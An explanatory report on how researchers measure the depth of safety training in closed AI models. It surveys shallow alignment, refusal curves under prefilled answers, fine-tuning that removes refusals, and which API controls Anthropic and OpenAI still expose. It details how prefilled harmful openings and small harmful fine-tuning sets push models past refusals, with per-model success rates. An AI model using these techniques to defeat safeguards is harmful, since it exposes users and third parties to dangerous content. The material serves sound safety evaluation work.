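# Measuring the safety robustness of closed AI models without access to their weights

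## What is alignment depth, and how is it measured with the weights in hand?

A closed model is a language model whose developer keeps its weights private. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Other people can use a closed model only through an app or an API, which lets programs send requests and receive answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Developers of both kinds use safety training to make their models decline to help with, for instance, weapons or fraud. Anyone can check whether a model declines a plain request by sending one. It is harder to find out how firmly the behaviour holds when a user works against it, or when a customer trains the model further for a harmless purpose and accidentally weakens its safety.

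Alignment depth is how far a model's safe behaviour persists after something pushes it past its usual opening refusal, or after further training. Researchers developed the measurements on open-weight models, whose internals they can read and alter. However, the most capable models tend to be closed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well safety training withstands modification, reports that the best open-weight models lag by several months. Outsiders who test a closed model therefore use substitutes for measurements they could make exactly with the weights.

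### Why a refusal hangs on its first words

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. From the user's request and whatever the answer contains so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the answer and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

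$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the request, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything in the answer before it. The calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the earlier tokens, so if a user supplies the beginning of the answer (a prefill), the model continues it as it would its own text.

A language model is first trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces the base model, which continues text and has not been trained to refuse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) outlines the usual next steps: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training a reward model on people's choices between answers, and optimising the language model against that reward. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Each method changes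 how likely the model is to produce particular answers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training only makes refusals more probable and leaves the ability to produce harmful content in place. The paper extrapolates this from research on reasoning, but experiments on refusals fit it well.

The best-known of these come from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), first released as a preprint in June 2024. The paper tested small open-weight models from Meta's Llama 2 family, released in 2023, and Google's Gemma family, released in early 2024. Its results describe that older generation of models.

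On HEx-PHI, a test set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues then started the answers of the base models, which had received no safety training, with such openings. Without them, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When its answer had to begin with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and a slightly longer apology reduced it to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, the same two openings cut the rate from 85.4% to 8.7% and 1.0%. Base models are trained on ordinary text that contains many refusals, so they will continue a refusal that has been started for them.

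The probability of a harmful answer h to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, so training can reduce it to zero by changing only the first token, h₁. In the extreme case, π(h₁ | x) is zero and the probability of the rest of the answer, given x and h₁, is one. The model then passes any test that consists of plain requests, but completes the harmful answer if h₁ is supplied. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and suggest two reasons why training would produce it. People who write example answers do not naturally begin with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards on answers it generates itself, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful beginnings from which it could learn to recover.

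Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical explanation. If the base model can already complete a refusal with near certainty after the first few tokens, the later tokens provide almost no training signal. They prove that in that case there is an upper bound on how much training can change the later probabilities, and that this bound shrinks with the model's remaining uncertainty. The theorem describes an idealised case. On real answers from two Llama base models, the next-token probability rose steeply after the opening but levelled off at roughly 0.5, which Lyu and colleagues read as a softer form of the same tendency. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also blame weak training signals late in the answer, but attribute them to the longer chains of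 context that later tokens depend on.

### Divergence from the base model, position by position

With the weights of both the safety-trained model and its base model, a researcher can see where in an answer the training took effect. The usual tool is Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

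The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as P puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under Q. Suppose there were only two tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a harmful answer. If the safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 1.34 (using natural logarithms).

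Qi and colleagues computed, at each position k,

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{aligned}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \parallel \pi_{base}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where y was a harmful answer that they had prepared in advance. Neither model wrote its own text. Both ran along the same harmful answer, and the researchers compared the predictions at every token. In both model families the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Bach and colleagues found the same slope on the newer Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within twenty tokens.

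High divergence does not guarantee safety, though. Qi and colleagues point out that KL divergence does not show the direction of change, so a model that had become more harmful than its base would also score high. Bach and colleagues object that the measure averages over the whole vocabulary and so hides which tokens have changed. When they listed the tokens that the base model still favoured more than the safety-trained model did, most were punctuation and formatting. To test whether these tokens mattered, they penalised them at every step of generation. Divergence stayed high throughout the answer, and the share of harmful prefills that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%. This result is better evidence of a link between divergence and safety than the slope alone.

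Divergence is harder to interpret in models that reason before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same formula to a reasoning model, averages it over all samples at each position, and reports divergence that stays high on safety questions and low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that first assesses the request and then decides. This model differed sharply from the base model from the first token, but so did a version without the safety training, because both had learned to assess first, while the base model starts answering immediately. Only comparing those two versions isolated the effect of the safety training, which peaked around the decision. The choice of comparison model can therefore change the result, and safety is not necessarily decided at the early positions in a model that assesses first.

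### The refusal curve

Another measure uses the model's behaviour instead of its probabilities. The researcher takes a harmful answer, supplies its first k tokens as a prefill, lets the model continue and records whether it refuses. Plotting the share of refusals against k gives the refusal curve, which would be flat for a deeply aligned model.

Qi and colleagues measured the share of continuations that a GPT-4 judge rated harmful. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it rose from near zero to 42.1% after five prefilled tokens, then more slowly to 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after forty. They then trained the model on 256 additional examples in which a harmful beginning is followed by a refusal, along with harmless material to preserve its other abilities. The harmful share fell to 2.8% at five tokens and 4.5% at forty, and divergence from the base model rose at later positions, so both measures improved in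 this case.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) extended the curve to 2,500 tokens and to newer models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. A prefill of 25 tokens cut refusals from about 100% to below 10%. The kind of training that Qi and colleagues proposed helped, but its effect weakened as prefills grew longer. With 500 prefilled tokens, a Gemma 2 model with that training refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%.

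*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports a much lower harmful rate under prefilling, 6.74%, for a recent model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before any extra safety training. Ranking that model against the others on this basis would be rash because the scores depend heavily on the protocol. Bach and colleagues measured 23.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model for which Qi and colleagues had found 42% to 57%. Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases, which would miss refusals that came later or used other words. The GPT-4 judge instead rated harm, and a continuation can be harmless without being a refusal.

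Newer safety training makes this scoring problem worse. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse, but gave GPT-5 Thinking what *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls safe-completion training, which focuses on what the output contains. A model trained this way may respond safely without using any stock refusal that a keyword search would find.

The curve also varies only the length of the harmful beginning. Lyu and colleagues showed that a short harmful passage placed well inside a refusal can still turn the answer harmful. They conclude that depth alone doesn't fully describe the weakness, and that a model should be able to recover at any point in its answer.

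### How much fine-tuning it takes to remove refusals

Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller set of data. Each training step computes gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to make the training examples more probable, and then adjusts the weights. The fewer fine-tuning steps it takes to remove a model's refusals, the less robust its safety training is.

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its harmful rate on HEx-PHI rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradients were largest at the first few token positions, where the fine-tuned model also diverged most from the original. To test whether those positions were responsible, they devised a training objective that penalises change strongly in the first five tokens and lightly afterwards. Fine-tuning the Llama model on harmful examples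 led to a harmful rate of 4.6% with this constraint, compared with 88.9% without it. Fine-tuning on a harmless dataset of dialogue summaries also raised the rate, from 1.5% to 23.4% without the constraint and to 3.2% with it.

A model with a good refusal curve can still be vulnerable to fine-tuning. The model that Qi and colleagues trained to recover from harmful beginnings remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. A Gemma 2 model with the same kind of training refused 90% of requests after a 100-token prefill, but only 10% after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions for fifty steps. Reporting only one of these measures may therefore overstate a model's robustness.

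Very different safeguards can be compared by counting the fine-tuning steps they withstand. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write that existing safety fine-tuning struggles to withstand more than a few dozen adversarial steps. They instead removed text on dual-use biology from the training data before building their models, which then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text. However, this result measures resistance to learning missing knowledge, not how long a model keeps refusing. The count also depends on how well the tester chooses the training settings. Hossain and colleagues therefore searched over settings, with 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack, and reported the worst result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They ran nine kinds of attack against 21 open-weight models. On a harmfulness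 scale from 0 to 1, every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack.

### What an evaluator has to have

All three yardsticks concern model-level robustness, which is how well the model itself behaves safely without filters. System-level robustness is how well the whole product, including its filters and monitoring, prevents harmful output. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes using both layers, with models trained to withhold detailed instructions and monitors that run across the whole system. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says developers are adopting this layered strategy to limit the harm when a single safeguard fails. A product can therefore be robust even if its model's alignment is shallow. *UniSAFE* (2026) treats an error message or an empty response as a refusal by the system, and generated text that declines the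 request as a refusal by the model.

Evaluators also differ in how much of the system they can reach. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, whose title states one side of a continuing dispute, distinguish four kinds of access:

- **Black-box access** lets the evaluator send inputs and study the outputs. It gives no view of the model's internal workings.
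- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities from which the software draws tokens. There are many shades of it, depending on what the developer exposes.
- **White-box access** covers everything inside the model, including weights and gradients. The evaluator can also fine-tune it.
- **Outside-the-box access** means information about how the developer built and deployed the system, for instance training data, code and the results of internal tests. It supplements the other kinds and does not by itself let anyone query the model.

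The yardsticks make different demands:

| Requirement | Divergence by position | Refusal curve | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model or similar comparison model | yes | no | no |
| Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | yes | no | no |
| Control over the beginning of the answer | yes | yes | no |
| Gradients, or a service that trains on request | no | no | yes |

A downloaded model with a published base version meets all these requirements. A closed model almost always fails the first, because developers rarely offer the base model to the public. It also fails the second, because APIs that return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) usually give them only for the most likely tokens, and the KL sum requires all of them. Whether an evaluator can control the beginning of the answer depends on the developer and the model. Developers do not share gradients,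 and the nearest substitute is a fine-tuning API, which trains the model on a customer's data, subject to the developer's screening. Even with prefill or fine-tuning access, an evaluator cannot be sure of reaching the model without its filters, because black-box access, as Casper and colleagues note, does not allow anyone to study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system.

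## Which controls do developers give outside users?

An API request can include settings as well as text, and the developer decides which settings each model accepts. Five controls matter for measuring alignment depth: prefill, log-probabilities, sampling settings, a reasoning setting and fine-tuning. The main sampling settings, temperature and top-p, change how software draws tokens from the model's probabilities. Raising the temperature makes improbable tokens more likely to be drawn, while top-p limits the draw to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. The reasoning setting controls how much text, if any, the model generates to reason about a request before it answers.

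Anthropic and OpenAI both publish dated records of changes to their APIs. Each offered several of these controls in 2025 but had removed most of them from its leading models by autumn 2026. Older models usually keep a control after newer ones lose it, so what an outsider can do depends on the model as much as on the company. Anthropic's Claude models come in lines named Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, roughly from cheapest to most capable. OpenAI's GPT-6 family runs from Luna, the cheapest, through Terra and Sol to Astra.

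The table gives the position in late November 2026. "Unconfirmed" marks anything not established from the developer's own documentation.

| Developer | Prefill | Log-probabilities | Temperature and top-p | Switching reasoning off | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not from Opus 4.6 on; Haiku 4.5 and a few other older models accept it | No offer on record since October 2024 | Default values only on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5; Sonnet 4.6 accepts others; Opus 5 and Fable unconfirmed | Not on Fable 5 to 5.2 or Opus 5.5; restricted on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 | No offer on record since October 2024 |
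| OpenAI | No option listed in Chat Completions | Not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol; other GPT-6 models only with reasoning off; GPT-6.2 unconfirmed | Same as for log-probabilities | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna only; GPT-6.2 unconfirmed | Active existing customers only; new jobs end on 6 January 2027 |
| Google | Unconfirmed | Refused from Gemini 3 on, according to users; Gemini 4 unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
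| DeepSeek | Yes with downloaded weights; API unconfirmed | Yes with downloaded weights; API unconfirmed | Yes with downloaded weights; API unconfirmed | Depends on the model; API unconfirmed | Yes with downloaded weights; API unconfirmed |
| Mistral | Yes with downloaded weights; API unconfirmed | Yes with downloaded weights; API unconfirmed | Yes with downloaded weights; API unconfirmed | Depends on the model; API unconfirmed | Yes with downloaded weights; API unconfirmed |

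DeepSeek and Mistral are included for contrast because they publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can use these controls on a downloaded copy without the company's permission. Both companies can still block settings on their hosted APIs that the same weights would allow elsewhere. For Google's Gemini models, the reports of refused log-probabilities come from users and can't show whether a refusal is a policy, a temporary fault or a limit on one kind of account.

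### Prefill

A request to a chat model is a list of messages, each labelled with the role of its writer. Normally the last message comes from the user. To prefill, a customer of Anthropic added a final message labelled as the assistant's, and Claude continued from where it broke off. Anthropic's guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, whose code example uses a Claude model from June 2024, called this a "unique ability" and recommended it for everyday tasks such as skipping introductory sentences and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Prefilling an opening curly bracket, for instance, made Claude go straight to data in JSON, a format that programs can read.

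Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that the company was still expanding prefill in January 2025, when it added support for requests that use tools. In a later version of the guide, Anthropic limited prefill to requests without extended thinking, its name for reasoning before the answer. Under that rule, a refusal curve measured with prefill describes Claude with extended thinking turned off.

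Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model for which Anthropic announced the end of prefill. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a sister model for selected organisations, followed on 9 June, and both return an error when a request contains a prefill. The old guide's web address now leads to Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview*, a general introduction.

Sources conflict on whether Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 supports prefill. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from the software company Agno, states that no Claude model from 4.6 onwards supports it. *Fix Claude Opus Prefill Not Supported (2026)* (2026), from the anonymous website Claude Skills Guide, lists Sonnet 4.6 as accepting it. Agno is more likely to be right because it was repairing failures in its own product, and because Anthropic's migration guide describes the prefill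 error as applying to the 4.6 models in general.

A few older models still accept a prefill. When Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026, it warned that code written for Haiku 4.5 could break and listed prefill among the causes, which implies that Haiku 4.5 accepts it. Claude Skills Guide says that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 do too. The guide appears to be wrong about Sonnet 4.6, which weakens this evidence, but both models predate the first recorded removal of prefill. Anthropic has scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November, after which outsiders will probably be able to prefill only two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, both from autumn 2025.

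Anthropic has also withdrawn forced tool use, another way to constrain how the model responds. Customers can give a model tools, such as a search function, and forced tool use made the model call one instead of replying in text. Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, reject requests that force tool use. Customers can still require the data in a tool call to fit a fixed format, but the model decides whether to make the call.

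OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which goes back to October 2023, lists no launch of a prefill feature. According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's technical reference for its Chat Completions interface, customers can include earlier assistant messages in a conversation, but these messages have no field for instructing the model to continue from them. Experiments would be needed to find out whether any OpenAI model would continue an unfinished assistant message anyway. In November 2024, OpenAI introduced Predicted Outputs, which lets customers supply text they expect to see in the answer. The changelog presents it as a way to get long, largely predictable answers faster, for example when regenerating a document.

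### Sampling settings

Anthropic narrowed its sampling controls in stages. It reports that in May 2025 it lowered the default top-p for all models from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answers and reduce errors in tool calls. At 0.99, the software almost never draws from the least likely tokens that together hold the last 1% of probability. This matters to anyone looking for rare answers, but customers could still set the value back to 0.999. Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, let them set temperature or top-p, but not both.

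Anthropic removed the choice of sampling settings in Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. The model returns an error if a request sets a non-default value for temperature, top-p or top-k (which limits sampling to the k most probable tokens). Anthropic applied the same rule to Opus 4.8 in May and Sonnet 5 in June. In August it dropped all three settings from version 1.0 of its official Python library, describing them as part of a "long-deprecated surface", and in October it warned that they could cause an error on Haiku 5.5. Evaluators can still send these models the same request many times, but only at Anthropic's default settings.

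Sonnet 4.6 is an exception. On 3 November 2026 Anthropic announced that text from several older models would carry its watermark, a hidden mark that identifies text as AI-generated. It added that Sonnet 4.6 text might lack the mark if the request set non-default sampling values, which implies that the model accepts them. The release notes for Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and the Fable models do not mention sampling settings, so they give no sign that Anthropic has reopened them but do not confirm that they remain closed.

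### Log-probabilities and the reasoning switch at OpenAI

OpenAI's models offer either both sampling settings and log-probabilities or neither, depending on whether they use reasoning. OpenAI added log-probabilities to Chat Completions on 15 December 2023. It released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, but did not offer log-probabilities for its reasoning models. OpenAI tells developers that support for such parameters can vary by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

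OpenAI partly reversed this with GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025. The model's reasoning effort, which sets how much it reasons, could be set to "none", and this was the default. At that setting, GPT-5.1 and its successor GPT-5.2 accepted temperature, top-p and log-probability requests. For a time, outsiders could therefore read token probabilities from OpenAI's flagship model, provided it did not reason first.

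OpenAI kept the same condition for the GPT-6 family, but only some of the models can meet it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from any request with a reasoning effort other than "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but the lowest effort for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol is "low". Even when log-probabilities are available, they may describe an unusual configuration. GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at medium effort by default, so customers have to change the effort to "none" to get them.

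OpenAI states that Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not allow an effort setting of "none" or custom temperature or top-p values, and does not return log-probabilities. A control can also disappear quickly between versions of a model. GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 22 September, can answer without reasoning, but GPT-6.1 Sol, released on 29 September, cannot.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. OpenAI's announcement covers tool calls, edited conversations and a change to how the API handles instructions, but not sampling settings, log-probabilities or the reasoning switch. The two models may well have the same restrictions as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Until OpenAI documents this or someone tests it, researchers who include GPT-6.2 in a comparison should not assume that the restrictions do or don't apply.

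Anthropic's release notes from October 2024 to November 2026 list no launch of log-probabilities. They do not show what the company offered before that period or what it has privately given selected researchers.

### Always-on reasoning at Anthropic

Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, let customers choose whether it answered almost immediately or reasoned first. Anthropic later replaced fixed reasoning budgets with what it calls adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason and the customer adjusts only an effort level. Adaptive thinking became the only mode with Fable 5 in June 2026, and customers can no longer turn it off in a request to Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2.

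The change varied across the other lines. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5, released in July 2026, let customers disable thinking at high effort or below, but Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, rejects any attempt to do so. Sonnet 5.5, released six days later, lets customers turn off the thinking that precedes the answer at high effort or below, but the model may still think between tool calls. Since October 2026, Anthropic has let programs query whether a given model accepts either setting, so evaluators don't have to find out by trial and error.

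Customers also see less of the model's reasoning than they used to. Since the release of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, the API has by default returned a summary of the reasoning, with the full text encrypted. Fable 5 returns no readable reasoning unless the customer requests a summary, and Anthropic says the model never returns the raw text. Hidden reasoning complicates any test that concerns the first words of an answer, because the model may already have generated a long passage that the tester can't see.

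Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to restrict the reuse of a model's hidden reasoning after a customer edits the conversation. API customers normally send the whole conversation with each request, so they can rewrite earlier messages. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, returns an error if a customer changes an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that the model produced after it. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic had applied this error by default only to accounts created from 31 August. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's Responses API, the newer alternative to Chat Completions, instead drops the earlier reasoning after such an edit and continues without it, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*. The company warns that this can make answers worse. An evaluator who rewrites part of a conversation to see how the model reacts may therefore change both the content of the conversation and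 how much of its own reasoning the model still has.

### Fine-tuning

OpenAI spent two years expanding its fine-tuning API before it began to close it. In April 2024 it added checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from partway through training. It opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to all API users in August and added fine-tuning by direct preference optimisation in December. In May 2025 it launched reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards the model for answers that score well. The last expansion in the changelog, in June 2025, concerned GPT-4.1. OpenAI had listed fine-tuning among the interfaces that supported GPT-4.1, but did not list it for GPT-5, which appeared that August. The newest OpenAI models that outside users could fine-tune were therefore already ageing when the closure began.

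OpenAI set out the closure in three steps:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run fine-tuning could not start.
- From 2 July 2026, organisations lost the right to create new jobs unless they had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to create new jobs either.

Research groups without a fine-tuned model in regular use have been shut out of fine-tuning since July at the latest. Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model, which will happen soon for most customers. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes either model on the last permitted day will have about a week to test the result.

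The choice of models had already narrowed. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer wrote that only versions of GPT-4.1 were available for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 model for shutdown on 23 October 2026. If the customer was right, that leaves only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

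Microsoft, which sells OpenAI models through its Foundry cloud service, offered a partial extension. It invited customers to begin fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by 31 March 2026 and said it would be the only provider of that service from April. It promised to keep GPT-4o training open until at least the end of September and to run the resulting models until 31 March 2027. The offer excluded anyone who had not signed up by March, and it is unconfirmed whether Foundry still accepts training jobs.

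Anthropic's release notes list no fine-tuning service between October 2024 and November 2026. They cover Anthropic's own platform, so they might not list a service that a cloud company ran independently for Claude models.

### The reasons developers give

The companies explain these changes unevenly, and often not at all. Anthropic announced the end of prefill in one sentence and gave no reason. It directs customers to other ways of controlling format, chiefly structured outputs, which guarantee that an answer follows a specified data format. Structured outputs left their test phase on 29 January 2026, a week before Opus 4.6 came out. They replace the use of prefill that Anthropic had promoted most, but they do not help an evaluator because they do not let a customer choose an answer's opening words.

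OpenAI describes temperature, top-p and log-probabilities as incompatible with reasoning. This explains when the controls are unavailable, but not why a reasoning model could not return, for example, the probabilities of its final answer. Anthropic tells customers to use the effort setting where they once adjusted or disabled thinking. Both companies are moving from several technical settings to a single one that is easier to explain, although neither gives simplification as the reason in its release notes.

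OpenAI emailed customers to tell them it was ending fine-tuning. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, another thread on the developer forum, a customer quotes the company as "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform". According to Tessl, a software company, OpenAI argued that its newest models reduce the need for fine-tuning. This commercial reason applies to customers who want a model adapted to their business, but researchers who fine-tune a model to test how well its refusals survive still need fine-tuning, however good the model is.

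When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it introduced a category of blocked request for attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. It based this category on its terms of service, which prohibit reverse engineering and duplicating the model's outputs. Detailed outputs can help a competitor train an imitation. The same argument could extend to log-probabilities, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes it in these records.

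Neither company's release notes give safety as the reason for removing prefill, sampling settings or log-probabilities. Removing prefill does prevent users from using it to push a model past its opening refusal, whether or not Anthropic intended this.

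## What does prefilling the answer reveal?

A chat app displays a conversation as separate messages, but the model receives one text. Software joins the messages and inserts special tokens, called role markers, where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Normally the text stops just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there. To prefill an answer, the software adds the supplied words after that marker and leaves the turn open, so the model continues from them.

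The position of the marker matters because of how developers train chat models. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* that safety training typically pairs a harmful request in the user's turn with a refusal in the assistant's turn. The model learns to refuse requests that come before the marker, but gets little training in rejecting harmful text after it, where its own response normally appears.

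*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examined the internal states of small open-weight models during a prefill. These models process text from left to right, so words added after a request cannot change the internal state computed while processing it. Kwon trained a simple classifier to detect harmful requests from that state. A model with 1.5 billion weights refused 100% of harmful requests without a prefill and 3% with a short affirmative one. The classifier gave the requests that the model answered after the prefill an average harm score of 0.975, about the same as requests it refused without the prefill (0.966) and far above harmless ones (0.055). A low refusal rate after a prefill therefore does not prove that the model failed to represent the request as harmful.

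Kwon then blocked the early part of the answer from drawing on the prefill. Even in a base model, this cut harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while an equally large block elsewhere in the text left the rate unchanged. The prefill seems to work mainly because of the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text. Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, ran most of the experiments on models with fewer than four billion weights, although the base-model result also held at seven billion. If this finding holds for larger models, a refusal curve measures whether safety training has taught the model to interrupt its tendency to continue.

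### Continuing a turn or starting a new one

An API may accept a final assistant message but, instead of continuing it, close that turn with an end marker and open a new one. The model then starts a new reply, and the start of a reply is where it has learned to refuse. A test through such an API measures whether the model will reject an earlier message attributed to it, which gives little evidence of whether it can stop partway through a harmful answer.

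Anthropic documented that its models continue directly from prefilled text. When a developer doesn't document how its API handles prefill, an evaluator can supply a harmless sentence that stops mid-word. If the model repeatedly completes the word, the API is probably leaving the turn open.

In experiments on open-weight models, Zhang and colleagues inserted the markers that open an assistant turn into the middle of a harmful answer, and well-aligned models often began to refuse. The models' internal states at those markers also separated harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy, better than their states at the last word of the answer. An evaluator who mistakes a new turn for a continuation could therefore report a model with shallow alignment as robust.

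### Drawing the curve

To draw a refusal curve, an evaluator first chooses requests that the model almost always refuses without a prefill. The evaluator also needs harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would have a perfect curve. For each refused request, the evaluator then finds a harmful answer and cuts it at several lengths. Well-aligned models rarely write such answers, so Zhang and colleagues took them from a GPT model they had fine-tuned to comply. The answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The settings and the judge must stay the same at every length. The curve shows how often the model refused, but not how close it came to choosing a harmful continuation when it refused.

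The following invented example uses 200 requests and two models:

| Prefill length | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 99% | 95% |
| 10 tokens | 60% | 90% |
| 100 tokens | 10% | 85% |

An ordinary test sends only plain requests and ranks model A first because it refuses eight more of them than model B. With ten tokens of the answer prefilled, model B refuses 60 more requests than model A, and with a hundred tokens it refuses 150 more. Model A is safer for a user who simply asks, but its safe behaviour depends heavily on the opening words of its answer.

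Each point on the curve has a margin of error. For model A's 60%, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.068$$

or about 7 percentage points either way. This is far too small to account for the gap between the models at ten tokens, but a gap of five points there would mean little. The margin also covers only the chance involved in drawing 200 requests and one answer to each. It does not cover the choice of prefill. When Kwon tried six affirmative openings, refusals fell from 100% to between 0% and 37%, depending on the opening.

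### Results on closed models

Zhang and colleagues plotted a refusal curve for Claude Sonnet 4, presumably with extended thinking turned off, counting refusals with the same keyword search they used for the open-weight models. Claude refused fewer than 25% of the harmful requests in AdvBench after a 100-token prefill. Across four test sets, refusals fell to roughly 0–15% as the prefills grew to 2,500 tokens. The paper includes examples in which Claude wrote long harmful answers, so the decline isn't merely an artefact of the keyword search.

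The researchers then added a second assistant message after the harmful prefill. Claude's refusals rose to at least 90% at every length and on all four test sets. Zhang and colleagues infer that the extra message reinserted the role markers, as in their experiments on open-weight models. But they could not see the text that Anthropic's software assembled. If the software merged the two messages into one, the added word caused the change rather than a marker. Either way, a small difference in how the API builds the text can move the refusal rate from one end of the scale to the other.

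Li and colleagues tested more services, but at only one point each instead of along a curve. For every request, another model wrote a short passage that treated the request as something to fulfil, and the researchers supplied this passage as the start of the answer. They used the 520 requests in AdvBench and the unsafe requests in XSTest, a set that also contains safe requests that merely sound dangerous. A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, judged each response nine times, and the majority decided. The table gives the percentage of responses that it judged harmful:

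| Service | AdvBench, plain | XSTest, plain | AdvBench, with passage | XSTest, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prefix feature | 1.73 | 0.00 | 59.62 | 45.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, text completion | 40.58 | 53.50 | 93.46 | 92.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.54 | 1.00 | 75.77 | 66.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.77 | 0.00 | 83.85 | 73.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.50 | 2.50 | 7.31 | 12.00 |
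| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.92 | 1.50 | 3.46 | 2.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.73 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

The paper counts eight commercial models, but it lists DeepSeek V3.2 twice, so there are seven distinct ones. Its discussion also attributes Gemini 3 Flash's AdvBench figures to Gemini 3 Pro. The figures above come from the paper's results table.

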